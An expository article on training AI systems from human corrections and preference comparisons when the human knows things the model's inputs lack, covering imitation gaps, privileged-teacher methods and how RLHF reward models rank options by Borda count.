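# Learning from human corrections whose reasons lie outside the model's inputs

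## Corrections and the reasons behind them

People who work with AI systems often overrule them. A driver leaves the suggested route, or a doctor admits a patient despite a low risk score. Developers collect these interventions and train on them because a person's objection is some of the best evidence of what the system should have done. A *correction* here is a human's change to what a model did, or a judgement against it, that is then used to train or guide the model.

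The person correcting a model often knows more about the situation than the model is given. The model's *visible inputs*, written X, are everything it has to go on when it must act. A *hidden reason*, written U, is a variable that led the person to make the correction but is absent from X. The training record keeps X and the correction but usually not U, so developers have the corrections without some of the information that explains them.

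### How a correction reaches the model

In the simplest form of correction, the human replaces the model's proposed action or label with another, and the developers store the pair (x, a), where x is the input and a is the human's action or label. Training then raises the probability that the model gives to a when it receives x, usually by minimizing −log p(a | x) summed over the stored pairs. When the pairs come from an expert doing the job, this is called *imitation learning*.

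A comparison takes less work, because the human judge only has to pick the better of two outputs for the same input, not produce a good one. Developers commonly fit a *reward model* to these choices. This is a function r(x, y) that scores an output y for an input x, fitted so that the probability of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ is 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for y₁ gives about 88%. The reward model then replaces the judge in a further round of training, which pushes the main model toward high-scoring outputs.

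A person can also just write a comment. The comment can go into the model's input, where it guides only that decision. Or someone (now often another model) can rewrite the output to fit the comment, and the rewritten version becomes a training example like any other corrected action.

Each of these attaches a human verdict to an x, but only the comment can record U itself. The log, for example, records a detour but not what caused it.

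### The washed-out road

Suppose a delivery planner receives a map, current traffic and the weather. It can send a driver to a village by a short road, which takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 60 if it is washed out, or by a detour, which takes 20. Across a set of trips, the planner's inputs are identical, but the short road is washed out on 30% of them. Only the driver knows when, perhaps because a colleague phoned. The planner proposes the short road every time. The driver accepts on the 70% of trips when the road is clear and takes the detour on the rest.

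Here X is the map, the traffic and the weather, U is the state of the road, and the driver always chooses the right route. The input is the same for every trip in the log, but the driver takes the short road seven times in ten and the detour three times in ten. Nothing in the log distinguishes the two groups of trips. A planner that copies the driver loses time as a result, and the next section calculates how much.

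In 2021, Amazon gave researchers a real and much messier version of the problem. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which cover 9,184 routes that the company's drivers drove in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas. Contestants trained models on 6,112 of the routes and predicted the order of stops on the other 3,072. Amazon wanted the models to learn what experienced drivers know, including standards of convenience and safety that no explicit cost function captured. The records include coordinates, package sizes, delivery windows and average transit times between stops, but they have no field for road closures. Amazon also removed anything that could identify a driver, so a model has no direct way to separate one driver's habits from another's. Konovalenko and Iversen (2024) later released *Last-mile delivery route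 deviations dataset*, which pairs planned with actual stop sequences and identifies the driver, making that separation possible.

### Four kinds of reason

Closed roads and personal habits are different kinds of reasons for a correction, though neither is visible in Amazon's data. Other corrections look just as hard to explain but have no hidden variable behind them. We can sort most corrections by asking whether two situations with identical visible inputs could deserve different corrections, where the deserved correction is the one that is right by the person's own standards once all the facts are known. If c(x, u) is the correction a situation deserves, with x the visible inputs and u the hidden variables, the test is whether c can change while x stays fixed.

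| Kind of reason | On the delivery route | Could identical inputs deserve different corrections? |
|---|---|---|
| A fact no input records | The short road is washed out | Yes |
| A pattern in the input that the expert cannot describe | The driver glances at the traffic map and can tell, without knowing how, that a junction is about to jam | No |
| A fact missing from the model's learned knowledge | The inputs include the date, but the planner never learned that a market fills the high street on first Saturdays | No |
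| A difference in standards | One driver avoids narrow lanes; another cares only about the clock | Yes, unless the inputs identify the driver |

Only the unrecorded fact and the difference in standards strictly involve a U. The indescribable pattern and the missing knowledge are hidden from somebody, but in both cases the planner already receives everything it needs to give the right answer.

The boundaries depend on what the inputs contain. If the planner receives the date, it can learn that every first Saturday needs the same correction for the market. Without the date, the market is an unrecorded fact, because the planner can't tell which Saturdays have it. Similarly, if the inputs include a driver identifier, a difference in standards between drivers becomes an ordinary pattern in X. Standards still differ from facts because two drivers could agree on every detail of the trip and still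 choose differently, and no road sensor could resolve that difference.

Missing knowledge also differs from an indescribable pattern in that somebody can state it. One sentence about the market can replace many logged detours. A column on Polanyi's paradox in Communications of the ACM criticizes AI developers for neglecting this. It compares their habit of making systems relearn known rules from data to joining a company, refusing to hear its standard procedures and insisting on working them out by observation.

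Plain error falls outside all four categories. Suppose the driver remembers last week's flood and takes the detour, but the short road is clear. The trip takes 20 minutes instead of 10, so the correction is wrong by the driver's own standards. Error also produces different corrections on identical inputs, so a driver who is mistaken 30% of the time looks the same in the log as one who knows whether the road is flooded.

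*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that packers at Alibaba's warehouses departed from the software's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages. The study separates "information deviations", where the worker knew something the algorithm did not and had a better solution, from "complexity deviations", where the worker disliked the instruction or could not carry it out precisely. The researchers then trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomized experiment, this reduced the switching rate for those packages from 29.5% to 23.8%. Some of what led packers to switch boxes could therefore be predicted from data the company already had, and to that extent it was not a hidden variable.

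*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) analyzed 1.4 million package deliveries in Shanghai and compared the couriers' choice of next stop with the fastest route. The couriers strongly favored the nearest stop, and their routes were a median of 54% longer in predicted travel time than the fastest ones. Actual times also exceeded the predictions by a median of 51%, from which Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul infer that the couriers had no better information about traffic than the algorithm. Some of the couriers' choices were surely mistakes. But the researchers computed the fastest routes themselves and do not know what navigation tools the couriers had, so the choices are departures from an ideal route, not corrections of a suggested one. Travel time is also only one measure of a good route. A courier who reaches an office while someone is there to sign avoids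 a second trip, and a courier who likes to clear nearby stops first may be following a different standard. The evidence of error is stronger for judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of the judges in its bail data did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### Broken legs and bicycles

The standard example of a justified override comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he asks the reader to imagine a formula that usually predicts correctly whether a certain professor will go to the movies on a given night. One night, the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should disregard the formula, however good its record. Better fitting would not prevent the mistake, because every variable in the formula can have the same value on a night when the leg is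 broken as on a night when it isn't. The broken leg is an unrecorded fact like the washed-out road, but a rarer one.

Meehl did not mean this as a general license to override formulas. His book's main finding was that simple formulas tend to match or beat expert judgement, and in a 1989 review with Robyn Dawes and David Faust he warned that clinicians who are free to override a formula see too many exceptions. A broken leg is persuasive because anyone can check it and nobody doubts that it would prevent an evening out, but most clinical hunches have neither advantage.

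Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote about a different sort of knowledge, usually called *tacit knowledge*, which a person acts on but cannot fully state. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi (1962) writes in *Tacit Knowing*, and his first examples are riding a bicycle and swimming. A cyclist keeps her balance by coordinating many small muscular acts while attending to the ride, and if she turned her full attention to those acts, she could no longer coordinate them. Polanyi thinks that recognizing a face and diagnosing a disease work the same way. A medical student can read a list of symptoms in a textbook, but learns to use them only at the bedside, under a teacher.

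In an experiment he cites, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, but when asked which syllables these were, they named the wrong ones. The knowledge was missing only from what they could report, since everything they used to anticipate the shock was in front of them.

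A model can often learn a tacit skill from examples, but not an unrecorded fact. If the expert's correction depends only on the input, then it equals g(x) for some function g, even if nobody can write g down. Each corrected case gives the value of g for one input. With enough varied cases, and a model flexible enough to represent g, the errors can shrink toward zero. Polanyi makes a similar point about human pupils, who have to discover what the teacher can show through instances but cannot say. The column in Communications of the ACM describes the same pattern in machine perception. Attempts to program in the rules for recognizing faces and objects failed because people have no conscious theory of how they do it, and progress came once labeled examples were plentiful.

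For the washed-out road, no function g(x) can reproduce the corrections, because the correction c(x, u) also depends on u, and x is the same on all the trips in question. A planner that always gives the same answer to the same input must therefore disagree with the driver on at least 30% of these trips. In general, the lowest possible rate of disagreement is the average over x of 1 − max P(a | x), where the maximum is over the possible actions a. A million more trips would help estimate the 30% more precisely but would not reduce it.

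The "often" in "often learnable" is necessary. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) points out that an expert who beats a set of models may have information outside the models' inputs, or may be using a rule that none of those models can express, or both. Someone who compares the expert with a crude model could mistake one explanation for the other. The paper's example covers 2,893 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, grouped so that patients in each group matched on all nine recorded items used by a standard risk score. Within these groups, physicians were still more likely to admit patients who went on to do badly, though most of the 669 groups were tiny and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. No function of the nine items could separate those patients, but a function of the complete health record might,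 so "outside the model's inputs" here means outside those nine items.

### A nurse who thinks a patient is "off"

The hardest ordinary case comes from hospitals, where a nurse may tell a doctor that a patient is not right but be unable to say why. The patient's vital signs may be normal, and the early warning score, which adds up points for things like heart rate and blood pressure, may be low. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 articles on this kind of worry and cites several studies in which it came before any measurable change in vital signs. In one hospital's records, worry rather than a numerical trigger prompted nearly a quarter of the calls for an emergency team.

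It sounds like pure Polanyi. Whether a model could learn it depends on what the model receives.

Consider a model that sees only patients' charts, corrected by a nurse who also sees the patients. Two patients have the same numbers, but one has gone gray and is slightly slow to answer. They need different responses, and the model can't tell them apart. The nurse's knowledge is tacit, but it also rests on a fact missing from the model's inputs. Being unable to explain a judgment is different from having extra information, though both are true of this nurse.

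A patient's chart can still reflect a nurse's concern, though, because worried nurses check on a patient more often and each check leaves a timestamp. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used records of 63,285 intensive-care admissions to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. Patients who later deteriorated had 37.5 heart-rate entries on average, against 24.7 for the others. A model that used only how often staff recorded things scored 0.19 on the F-measure, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of bad outcomes caught. A conventional early warning score reached 0.16, and a model with both kinds of information reached 0.25. The comparison with the conventional score slightly favors the combined model, because the score was a fixed rule and the combined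 model's weights were fitted to the data. Sicker patients also probably get more frequent checks as a matter of routine, whether or not anyone is worried. Still, some of the nurse's concern seems to be *recoverable*, meaning that the model could infer it from the information it will have in use, including the history.

Researchers have turned nurses' intuition into a rating scale, and the commentary *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* (Zhao, Zhao and Liu, 2024) lists what the scale covers, including facial expression, skin color, gaze, responsiveness and abnormal behavior. A decent video would show most of these. If the model received video as well, the two patients with matching charts would have different inputs, and the model might learn from examples a previously unrecorded pattern that the nurse cannot describe. Polanyi gives an example of how much the medium matters.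 The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized him only when he saw a film of him walking.

Early signs suggest that video carries this sort of information. Mendu, Tesh and colleagues (2026), in *Video-based detection of Delirium in hospitalized adults*, used software to extract features from short recordings of patients on ordinary wards and classified delirium from them. *Accurate prediction of neurologic changes in critically ill infants using pose AI* describes predicting sedation and cerebral dysfunction from the movements of 115 infants in 4,705 hours of video. Both projects, however, predict a medical condition rather than whether a nurse is worried.

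The camera cannot detect clammy skin, and it may have missed what the patient's daughter said in the corridor. Byrne and colleagues strongly emphasize "knowing the patient", which means having a baseline to compare with, and a model has that baseline only if its inputs go back far enough. Some of the variation has nothing to do with the patient. Two nurses can notice the same pallor and disagree about how worried to be before waking a doctor.

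## What imitation learns when the reason is missing

The driver's log contains two different answers for the same input. The output that a planner trained on this log learns for that input depends on the loss, the formula that scores how far the planner's output is from the recorded correction. Training minimizes the average loss.

### Averaging over the hidden reason

When the correction is a number, such as a speed or a steering angle, developers commonly use squared error. For a fixed input x, the expert's action a still varies with U, but the model gives a single answer, f(x). The expected loss then splits into two parts:

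E[(a − f(x))² | x] = Var(a | x) + (E[a | x] − f(x))²

The first part is the spread of the expert's actions, which the model can't change. The second part is zero when f(x) = E[a | x], so the model learns the mean correction for that input.

When the correction is a choice among options, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the −log p(a | x) from the previous section. Suppose the planner gives the short road probability p. The driver takes that road on 70% of trips, so the expected loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is smallest where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7, the driver's own frequency. In general, the model converges to

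p(a | x) = Σᵤ P(u | x) π(a | x, u)

where π(a | x, u) is the probability that the expert, who sees both x and u, takes action a. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove this and call it policy averaging. The expert may follow a perfectly sharp rule for each value of u, but the model learns a blend of those rules, weighted by how often each u occurs with that x.

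The result assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to fit any function of x. And x includes everything visible, so if some feature of it happened to accompany washouts in the training data, the model would use that feature as a proxy. (Reward models trained on comparisons also average over hidden reasons, with complications of their own.)

An average of good actions can be a bad action. Suppose a crate lies in the road. The driver swerves two meters left if a cyclist is coming up on the right, and two meters right if the cyclist is on the left. The camera faces forward and doesn't record the cyclist in either case. If the two cases are equally common, the mean swerve is zero, and a model trained with squared error drives straight into the crate, which the driver never did. A model trained with cross-entropy over a set of possible swerves would avoid the crate but swerve toward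 the cyclist half the time.

### Four ways to make the same trip

A planner that has learned the 70/30 split can either always pick the likelier road or pick at random with those probabilities. Here is how both compare with the driver, and with a planner that ignores the driver's habits and always takes the detour.

| Who chooses, and how | Average trip | Agreement with the driver |
|---|---|---|
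| The driver, who knows the state of the road | 13 minutes | 100% |
| A planner that always makes the driver's most frequent choice | 25 minutes | 70% |
| A planner that copies the driver's frequencies | 23.5 minutes | 58% |
| A planner that always takes the detour | 20 minutes | 30% |

The driver spends 10 minutes on 70% of trips and 20 on the rest, for an average of 13 minutes. Always taking the short road would average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 minutes. The planner that copies frequencies also takes the short road 70% of the time, but its choice doesn't depend on the state of the road, so those trips average 25 minutes too. The other 30% take 20 minutes, which brings the overall average to 23.5.

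The best of the three planners agrees with the driver least often. Imitation treats every disagreement as equally bad, but an unnecessary detour wastes 10 minutes, while taking the short road when it is flooded wastes 40. The short road is therefore worth taking only if the chance of a washout is below 20%. The driver's most frequent choice is still the short road until that chance passes 50%, so a planner that copies the majority picks the wrong road when the chance is between 20% and 50%.

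Faithful imitation can therefore perform worse than the best policy possible with the same inputs, and training pushes the planner away from the better policy. A planner that takes the detour on 95% of trips averages 20.25 minutes, but its expected cross-entropy is 2.11, compared with 0.61 for a planner that copies frequencies.

Adding travel times to the log would not fix this by itself. The driver takes the short road only when it is clear, so every short-road trip in the log took 10 minutes and every detour took 20. A planner that compared average times would choose the short road every time.

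Measuring the mismatch differently doesn't solve the problem either. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a one-step decision with two hidden states and two actions where imitating the informed expert is strictly worse than the best policy based on the same observations. This holds even with infinite data, and for every measure in a broad family that compares the expert's probabilities with the learner's. The guaranteed shortfall approaches a quarter of the maximum reward when the observations give almost no information about the hidden state, and falls to zero when they reveal it completely.

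### The imitation gap

The *imitation gap* is the loss in performance when a learner imitates an expert who sees more than it does, though Weihs and colleagues use the term for the difference between the two policies. For the planner that copies frequencies, the gap is 23.5 − 13 = 10.5 minutes. Seven of those minutes come from not knowing about the road, which no planner with these inputs could avoid, and the other 3.5 come from imitating.

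Weihs and colleagues illustrate the gap with a small environment called 1D-Lighthouse. An agent starts in the middle of a row of squares numbered −N to N, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can see only i squares in each direction, but it remembers what it has seen and done.

When N = 4 and i = 1, the student can't see either end at the start. The teacher goes left in half of the training cases that look like this and right in the other half, so cross-entropy training gives each direction a probability of 50%. The teacher's instructions stay evenly split until an end comes into view at square 3 or −3, so the student steps at random until then. Seeing either end shows where the goal is, even if that end is empty, and from there the student copies the teacher perfectly.

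A student with the same eyesight could do much better by picking a direction and sticking to it until it sees an end. That takes 3 steps, while the random walk takes 9 on average. Both students then need another 4 steps on average, so the total is 7 for the direct walk and 13 for the random walk, compared with 4 for the teacher. The difference grows quickly with the size of the world, because the random walk takes (N − i)² steps on average to bring an end into view and the direct walk takes N − i.

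In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the student and the teacher could see and trained each pairing 25 times. When the teacher's range matched theirs, students did nearly as well as that range allowed, but they did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther. But the largest mismatches did not consistently give the worst results, which the simple theory doesn't predict.

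Sometimes the best action for the student never appears in the data. In another of their examples, Poisoned Doors, one of four doors needs a code and always gives 1 point. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2, and the arrangement changes every time. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and opens it. A student that copies the teacher opens one of those three doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It would do better to work out the code, but the teacher never enters one.

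Their remedy, ADVISOR, trains a second output of the student's network purely to imitate. The student imitates the teacher where that output closely matches the teacher's action, and elsewhere relies mostly on *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error from rewards. On Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR scored the maximum of 1, while pure imitation scored −0.59. Its advantage was less consistent on more realistic tasks. In a simulated home where the agent had to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded 88% of the time, against 77% for imitation and 79% for reinforcement learning. When the agent had to find a named object, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better, at 32% against ADVISOR's 30%. Because the method relies partly on trial and error, a route planner trained this way would have to drive into some washouts to learn how bad they are.

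### A worse driver can be a better teacher

Suppose the driver ignored the colleague's phone call and took the detour every time. The driver's average would rise from 13 minutes to 20, but a planner that copied this driver would average 20 minutes instead of 23.5.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give the general condition. The gap is zero if the expert's action is independent of what the expert sees, given what the learner sees (a ⊥ U | X). Once we know X, also knowing U doesn't help predict what the expert will do. The expert may know things the learner doesn't, provided they don't affect the expert's actions. The delivery driver violates this condition by choosing different roads on trips that look identical to the planner.

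Their method makes the teacher satisfy this condition, at least approximately. Two encoders turn the teacher's view and the student's view into vectors of the same kind. Training makes vectors from the same moment more similar and vectors from different moments less similar. Information that only the teacher has doesn't help match the pairs, so it tends to be left out of the vectors. The teacher then learns the task by reinforcement learning, using only these vectors, and the student uses the same policy with its own encoder.

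Mammadov and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks. In Corners, the goal is in one of four corners of a grid, and only the teacher is given its location. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees obstacles on all sides and the student sees only those in front of it. CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task. The table gives the students' success rates. In DAgger, one of the methods compared, the student acts and the teacher shows what it would have done in the situations the student reaches. SITT penalizes the teacher for actions the student can't copy.

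| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's recorded actions | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning with no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |

On Corners and TunnelVision, students did better with no teacher than with an ordinary well-informed one. On the fourth task, which involves running, RAIL's student scored 2,510, against 1,824 for reinforcement learning alone and −268 for copying. When Mammadov and colleagues gave students the teacher's view, the other imitation methods matched or came close to the teacher, which is good evidence that missing information had caused the failures. They also trained a network to read the teacher's vectors. It identified the agent's position perfectly but the goal corner only 25.4% of the time, about the same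 as guessing.

The method prevents the teacher's rewards from changing the encoders. When the researchers removed this restriction, the encoders began to carry the teacher's private information again, and the student's success on Corners fell to 28%. The method also needs matching records of both views, and it does not formally guarantee that the student can reproduce everything the teacher does.

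None of this transfers easily to a human expert. Developers can retrain a simulated teacher to forget the goal corner, but the delivery company can't make its driver forget the phone call. It wouldn't want to either, because the driver's outside knowledge makes the corrections valuable. The company could collect corrections from someone who sees only the planner's screen, and these would be easier to imitate, but they would lack that knowledge.

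### Reasons the model can work out

Some of the most successful robots of recent years learned from teachers that had far more information than they did. This worked because the robots could infer much of that information.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, trained two driving models in CARLA, a driving simulator. The first learned to imitate an expert, using an exact map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians around it. The second learned to imitate the first, using only a forward-facing camera, its speed and simple commands such as "turn left". This camera model completed every route in a standard test of the time, while a model trained directly on the expert's driving completed 20%. Most of what the map showed was also visible in the camera image, so the camera model mainly had to learn to recognize it there.

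With two-stage training alone, the student completed only 16% of the routes, even though its teacher was well informed. This rose to 64% when the teacher also labeled situations that the student had driven into, to 96% when it instead answered for every possible command at once, and to 100% with both. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result of direct training partly to the lack of artificial driving errors in their data, which earlier projects had added.

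By 2025, students trained this way still scored well below their teachers on harder tests. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) traced part of the gap to things the camera could not show, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a vehicle. When the teacher brakes for no visible reason, the student can only learn to brake now and then. They rewrote the teacher to ignore road users and traffic lights outside the student's view, to slow down at night and in heavy rain, and to leave more room when turning across traffic. The teacher's driving score stayed the same. The score of a student with an unchanged design rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a test with long routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on one with short routes.

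Other hidden reasons are missing from the current input but can be inferred from the recent past. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to walk on varied ground. In simulation, the walking policy received 17 facts about its surroundings and its own body, including friction, payload and motor strength, compressed into eight numbers. A real robot doesn't measure these facts directly. But a leg on a slippery floor doesn't move exactly as commanded, so a second network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands.

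In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with these estimates, 76.2% with the true values, and 52.1% without the second network. A version that tried to estimate the 17 facts themselves succeeded in 56.5%. So the model needs to recover only the part of U that changes what it should do. The estimates still contain errors, and *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) describes a follow-up method that retrains a two-legged robot's walking policy on the estimates so that it learns to cope with them.

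### When history misleads

History could help the delivery planner. Suppose a washout lasts all day, the van makes ten runs, and the planner's inputs now include that day's earlier runs and how long they took. One attempt at the short road is enough to show whether it is open.

The driver's log is a bad way to teach this. The driver makes ten trips a day, all by the short road on clear days and all by the detour on washout days. The planner learns to repeat the last choice, because that best predicts the next one. It picks the short road with 70% probability on the first run of the day, then repeats whichever choice it made. Its trips still average 23.5 minutes. The planner can't learn from the log to give up on the short road after a 60-minute trip, because the driver never made such a trip.

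In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) attribute this habit, which roboticists call latching, to the learner treating its own past actions as though the expert had chosen them. In their simplest example, one of five levers is right for the whole episode. The expert knows which, while the learner gets noisy feedback after each pull. If the expert pulls the right lever 95% of the time and the feedback is correct 80% of the time, a pull by the expert favors that lever over any particular other one by 76 to 1 (0.95 against 0.0125), while negative feedback counts against it by only 4 to 1. A learner that mistakes its own random pull for the expert's therefore becomes more confident in that lever each time it pulls it, even when the feedback is negative.

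In their experiments, learners trained on recordings sometimes matched the expert and sometimes kept pulling the first lever they had chosen, so that even after 2,000 pulls they were right one time in five. A small change in the noise could change which outcome occurred. Learners trained on the results of their own actions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. In two simulated running tasks, giving learners the last five time steps made their performance worse when they had trained on recordings, but not when they had trained with DAgger.

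For the van, DAgger would mean letting the planner's choice stand and then asking the driver which road would have been right. The driver would always name the detour after a 60-minute run and the short road after a 10-minute run. A planner trained on these answers loses about 15 minutes a day compared with the driver, however many runs there are. In a day of ten runs, its runs average 14.5 minutes. Ordinary corrections don't provide such data, because a driver who overrides the planner also prevents the trip that would have revealed the mistake.

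The past can also contain noise that even the expert didn't know about. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline tickets. Experts set the profit margin using knowledge of seasons and events that is missing from the data, but the final price also reflects operating costs that they didn't know at the time. Recent prices reflect both, so a model that imitates prices from the full history will learn some of the cost noise as if it were expert judgement. If the noise fades after a known number of steps, older history is unrelated to today's noise. The researchers can then separate expert judgement from noise by using only that older history to work out how the experts respond to what they see.

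How well a learner can infer a hidden state from past observations depends on how predictably that state changes. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) measure this with decodability error, the probability that the best guess at the hidden state, given the whole history, is wrong. In their model, each observation is misleading with a small probability. If the hidden state changes predictably, the error shrinks exponentially as observations accumulate, but if it changes randomly, old observations become less informative and some error can remain no matter how many there are.

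Their experiments with simulated walking robots mostly agree. When movement was predictable, DAgger with a well-informed teacher beat reinforcement learning on all three tasks and took less computing time. As the researchers added random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger, and giving the DAgger student a longer memory didn't help. In noisy conditions, students also learned better from a teacher trained with even more noise than they faced, probably because such a teacher reacts less sharply to small differences the students can't detect.

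### Reasons that come to light too late

In the original example, each trip is separate, and the planner can see the washout only when the van reaches it, after the time is already lost. If yesterday's road conditions don't help predict today's, a longer memory is useless. Swamy and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantees because the learner can't refine its estimate of a hidden variable that keeps changing and affects only a single step. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for checking whether imitation can succeed when the learner and the expert observe different things over several steps. One of its examples is a driver who reacts to car horns, recorded in a dataset that has only video.

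The planner can't do better than the 20-minute detour with only its current inputs. To do better, it must find out about the road before choosing. Imitation is particularly bad at teaching this, because an expert who already knows the answer has no reason to look for it. Weihs and colleagues built a grid full of lava in which the student starts in the dark but can turn on the lights with a switch. The teacher already knows the way, so it never touches the switch. Pure imitation scored 0 out of a possible 1. Pure reinforcement learning also scored 0 and almost always ended in the lava, while ADVISOR scored 0.8.

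The delivery planner's equivalent of the switch is a phone call to the village. Knowing the road's condition would cut the average trip from 20 minutes to 13, so calling would be worthwhile if it took less than seven minutes. The log contains no such call because the driver's colleague had already phoned.

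## What comparisons teach when judges know more

Developers train chatbots largely with reward models fitted to comparisons, a process known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A judge, like the driver, can have hidden reasons. An imitating model averages over those reasons, but a reward model combines them by a different rule and can misrank the options even with unlimited data.

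### Fitting scores to choices

The *Bradley-Terry model*, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, is a formula that turns the gap between two outputs' scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, using the same −log loss as in imitation learning. The model assumes that each output has one true score and that judges sometimes pick the worse output by chance, more often when the scores are close. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a useful approximation that often works well.

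Suppose the delivery company asks the driver before each trip which road is better. The planner's inputs are always the same, and the driver picks the short road 70% of the time. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons puts the short road's reward above the detour's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The driver never makes a mistake, and the detour is faster on average, but under that model the choices look like those of a driver who mildly prefers the short road and often makes mistakes. A planner trained only to maximize this reward would take the short road every time, just as if it copied the driver's most frequent choice. Developers usually also penalize the planner for moving far from its behavior before this training, which weakens the effect.

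Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) gave the general theory in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define *hidden context* as anything that affects preference judgements but is not an input to the model trained on them. This includes facts only the judge can see, the instructions the judge was following, random lapses and, when developers pool many people's choices, the judge's identity. Hidden context is broader than a hidden reason because it includes error.

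### The Borda count

Their main theorem is that the learned scores rank the alternatives by *Borda count*, which is each alternative's average win rate against the others across all the hidden contexts.

The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to any one score can reduce the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a beats b)

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The right side is the number of wins that a actually gets against all rivals, and the left side is the number the scores predict. So the fit reproduces each alternative's total, even if no set of scores could reproduce every individual matchup. If we count a's match against itself as half a win, the left side is the same increasing function of the score for every alternative, so more wins must mean a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From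 Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry.

An option's win rate depends on which options it is compared with. Suppose the map also has a coast road that always takes 25 minutes and a hill road that always takes 30.

| Route | Average time | Win rate, short road and detour only | Win rate, all four routes |
|---|---|---|---|
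| Short road (10 minutes, or 60 if washed out) | 25 minutes | 70% | 70% |
| Detour | 20 minutes | 30% | 77% |
| Coast road | 25 minutes | – | 43% |
| Hill road | 30 minutes | – | 10% |

The detour moves into first place because it always beats the two new roads, even though the driver's view of the short road and the detour has not changed.

Extra options happen to correct the ranking here, but they can also make a correct ranking wrong. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' constructions, option A is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, B is worth 3 in 90% and 1 in the rest, and C is always worth 2. A has by far the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B beats C 90% of the time, which raises B's overall win rate to 65% and gives it the top score.

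In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues showed that direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the main model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda ranking. They estimated the ranking's effect using a survey of 5,101 people about whether their next vehicle might be electric. The Borda count favored an answer that was no political group's first choice, while the average reward favored a different one. A modest shift in how often each answer appeared as a rival changed the Borda winner.

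The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models have to generalize, so their scores for different answers depend on each other. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one answer above another even when every judge prefers the second. Real reward models may therefore follow the Borda count only roughly.

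### The college grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. It could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, but 80% of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something else.

They give no utilities, but suppose high-income students get 1 from an answer without the grant information and 0 from an answer with it, while low-income students get 0 without it and 10 with it. The average utility is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 without the information and 0.2 × 10 = 2 with it. But 80% of comparisons favor leaving the information out, so the reward model scores the answer without it about 1.4 points higher. The comparisons would be the same if the information were worth 1,000 to each low-income student.

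Inconsistent judges would reveal slightly more than perfectly consistent ones, whose choices don't show how strongly they feel. If each student followed the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, the high-income students would prefer the answer without the grant only 73% of the time, and the low-income students would almost never choose it. That answer's overall share would fall to 58%. If the high-income students cared half as much, its share would drop just below 50% and the ranking would flip.

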